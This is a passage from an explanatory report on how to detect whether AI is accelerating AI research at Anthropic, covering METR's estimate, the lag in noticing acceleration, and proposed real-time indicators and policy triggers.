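Nobody outside Anthropic can apply this calculation to METR's estimate, because the estimate compares averages over two periods and Anthropic has not published how fast its research computing power grew. Anthropic could do the calculation itself, but a one-off change, such as giving every researcher a new tool, would temporarily raise the result.

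Acceleration can also be hard to see while it happens. METR dates the change at Anthropic from October 2025, yet Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was well within the range that the older trend predicted. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automated research could greatly speed up AI and that most of the public and policymakers might not notice at first.

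Investigations also take time. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do. METR's work at Anthropic took about eleven weeks, and on Cotra's timetable the pace of progress would soon be doubling in less time than that.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring several indicators in real time and agreeing beforehand what would make governments reconsider their assumptions. One of their suggested triggers is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic had reached that trigger by August 2026 depends on what counts as substantially automating research, since Claude led only 26 per cent of the research work but at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.
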